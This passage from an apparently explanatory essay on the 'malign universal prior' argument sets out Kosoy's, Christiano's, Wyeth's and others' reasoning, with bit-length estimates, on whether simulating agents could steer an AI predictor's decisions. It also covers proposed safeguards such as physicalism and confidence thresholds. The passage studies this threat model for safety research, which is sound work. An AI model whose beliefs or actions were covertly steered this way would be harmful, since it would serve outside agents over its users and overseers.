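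The "physicalism" part removes the bridge rule. Each hypothesis describes the physical world and the computations that take place in it, without marking any computation as the observer's. The comparison is then mostly between laws of physics, and Kosoy asks what the agents' hypothesis could explain about those laws that the true one doesn't. In the table, both universes take 200 bits, so the 109-bit lead would disappear. Kosoy allows for exceptions. It would be reasonable to take the simulators seriously if the value of a physical constant made sense only as one that simulators like to use.

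Kosoy expects physicalism to weaken malign hypotheses enough for other safeguards to work, but not to eliminate them. One safeguard is a confidence threshold: the system takes an action only if it is acceptable under every hypothesis above a certain probability. Christiano calculated that with a threshold of about one in a billion, the true hypothesis must be within 30 bits of the leading one to be considered, so it would be ignored if it were 109 bits behind.

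Christiano doubted that removing bridge rules would be enough, because agents would still gain from aiming at important decisions. Christiano thought the reasoner would also have to choose actions by their effect on what it values in the world, rather than by predictions of its own experience. Malign hypotheses might then account for most of its expected experiences without controlling what it does. Kosoy replied that the physicalist framework already judges actions roughly this way. Kosoy also suspects, but has not proved, that the framework would lead an AI and its user to the same beliefs because they inhabit the same universe. A commenter questioned whether programmers would have enough control over a system's hypotheses to build physicalism into it.

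### The same argument without the universal prior

David Matolcsi also thinks that the universal prior is not essential, and *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) gives a more general argument about simulations. Suppose that advanced civilisations run many simulations of moments just before important decisions. A predictor at such a moment may conclude that it is probably in a simulation. Its best prediction of what it will see next then depends on what the simulators plan to show it, and they can choose whatever will lead to the decision they want. This version doesn't need output tapes or a choice of universal machine, but the predictor must have good reason to believe that the simulations exist.

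Wyeth's essay examines how the two versions fit together. Wyeth calls the decision-maker's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. In a calculation that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai assumes that the two have the same laws P but different starting conditions. The shortest descriptions of the real decision-maker's planet and of a simulated one then have lengths

$$K(P)+K(I_P\mid P)+K(\text{planet})\quad\text{and}\quad K(P)+K(I_A\mid P)+K(\text{simulation})$$

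where I_P and I_A are the starting conditions, and the last terms are the lengths of the addresses. The simulators and their technology add nothing, because they develop from the starting conditions by themselves. If the addresses are equally long, each simulation has about the same weight as the real planet, and Adversaria might run a trillion simulations.

A reply under the essay denied that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. Whether they do depends on how a program finds them. If each simulation needs its own 80-bit address in space, as a planet would, the trillion addresses have a combined weight of about 2^−40, a gain of 40 bits over a single simulation. If the program instead looks up a simulation by its number in a list, each number takes about 40 bits to specify, which cancels the gain.

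Wyeth used to think that the argument couldn't work, because if the universal prior is correct to assign a high probability to a simulation, then we should too, and nobody has attacked anything. Conversations at a conference on agent foundations, above all with Sam Eisenstat, changed Wyeth's mind. The universal prior gives no more weight to data from a sensor attached to a computer on an inhabited planet than to data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. We know that anyone who makes predictions is part of the universe, so we aren't surprised that our data come from an inhabited planet. A program with agents can include this information with almost no added length, because the agents imitate only decision-makers. The universal prior is therefore mistaken in a way that agents could exploit.

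Wyeth still doubts that such agents would shift the universal prior's predictions. Adversaria has to be simple, produce intelligent life by itself, and do so fairly early, in case late times take too many bits to specify. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power, and they have to strongly want to influence other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with other civilisations like theirs. Predictoria has to be computable, and its decision-makers have to be able to work out what the simulators want. Wyeth compares the argument to telling someone that their consciousness is evidence for a conscious creator, and that they should therefore try to guess what the creator wants.

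Time is also on the decision-maker's side. To predict an intervention, a program has to specify when it happens, and the weights of all the possible moments t obey

$$\sum_t 2^{-K(t)}\le 1$$

so no more than 1,000 moments can each have a weight of at least one in 1,000. After a year of one prediction per second, a typical moment takes about 25 bits to specify. Each moment that passes without an intervention also rules out the programs that predicted one. Wei Dai replied that the simulators can keep starting new simulations that agree with everything observed so far. Wyeth still expects the total weight of future interventions to shrink, but slowly, because some late moments have very short descriptions. Fear of the simulators could therefore affect decisions for many years, especially at important moments. Overall, Wyeth's guess is that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

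### How much depends on emergence

The malign prior argument assumes surprisingly little about how agents emerge. One suitable program is enough, and it can be as long as the description of the decision-maker's own universe. Our universe shows that laws of that length can produce agents, if a computer can simulate those laws. Agents don't have to be common among short programs. They also don't have to appear quickly, because the universal prior ignores running time. In the first table, the agents would still be 9 bits ahead if it took another 100 bits to single out a universe that produces them.

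The agents don't have to control their whole world to shift the predictions, as long as they control a channel with a short description. Working out which way the predictions shift would require much more of a theory, because it would have to forecast what agents in the programs with the most weight in the prior want. Kosoy assigns this task to metacosmology.

Even a perfect theory of how often agents emerge would not settle whether they could shift the predictions. In Cohen's estimates, emergence accounts for 18 of the 81 bits the agents need. If agents appeared in every universe, those 18 bits would fall to zero, but the agents would still need 63 bits, compared with 30 for a program that finds important data without them.
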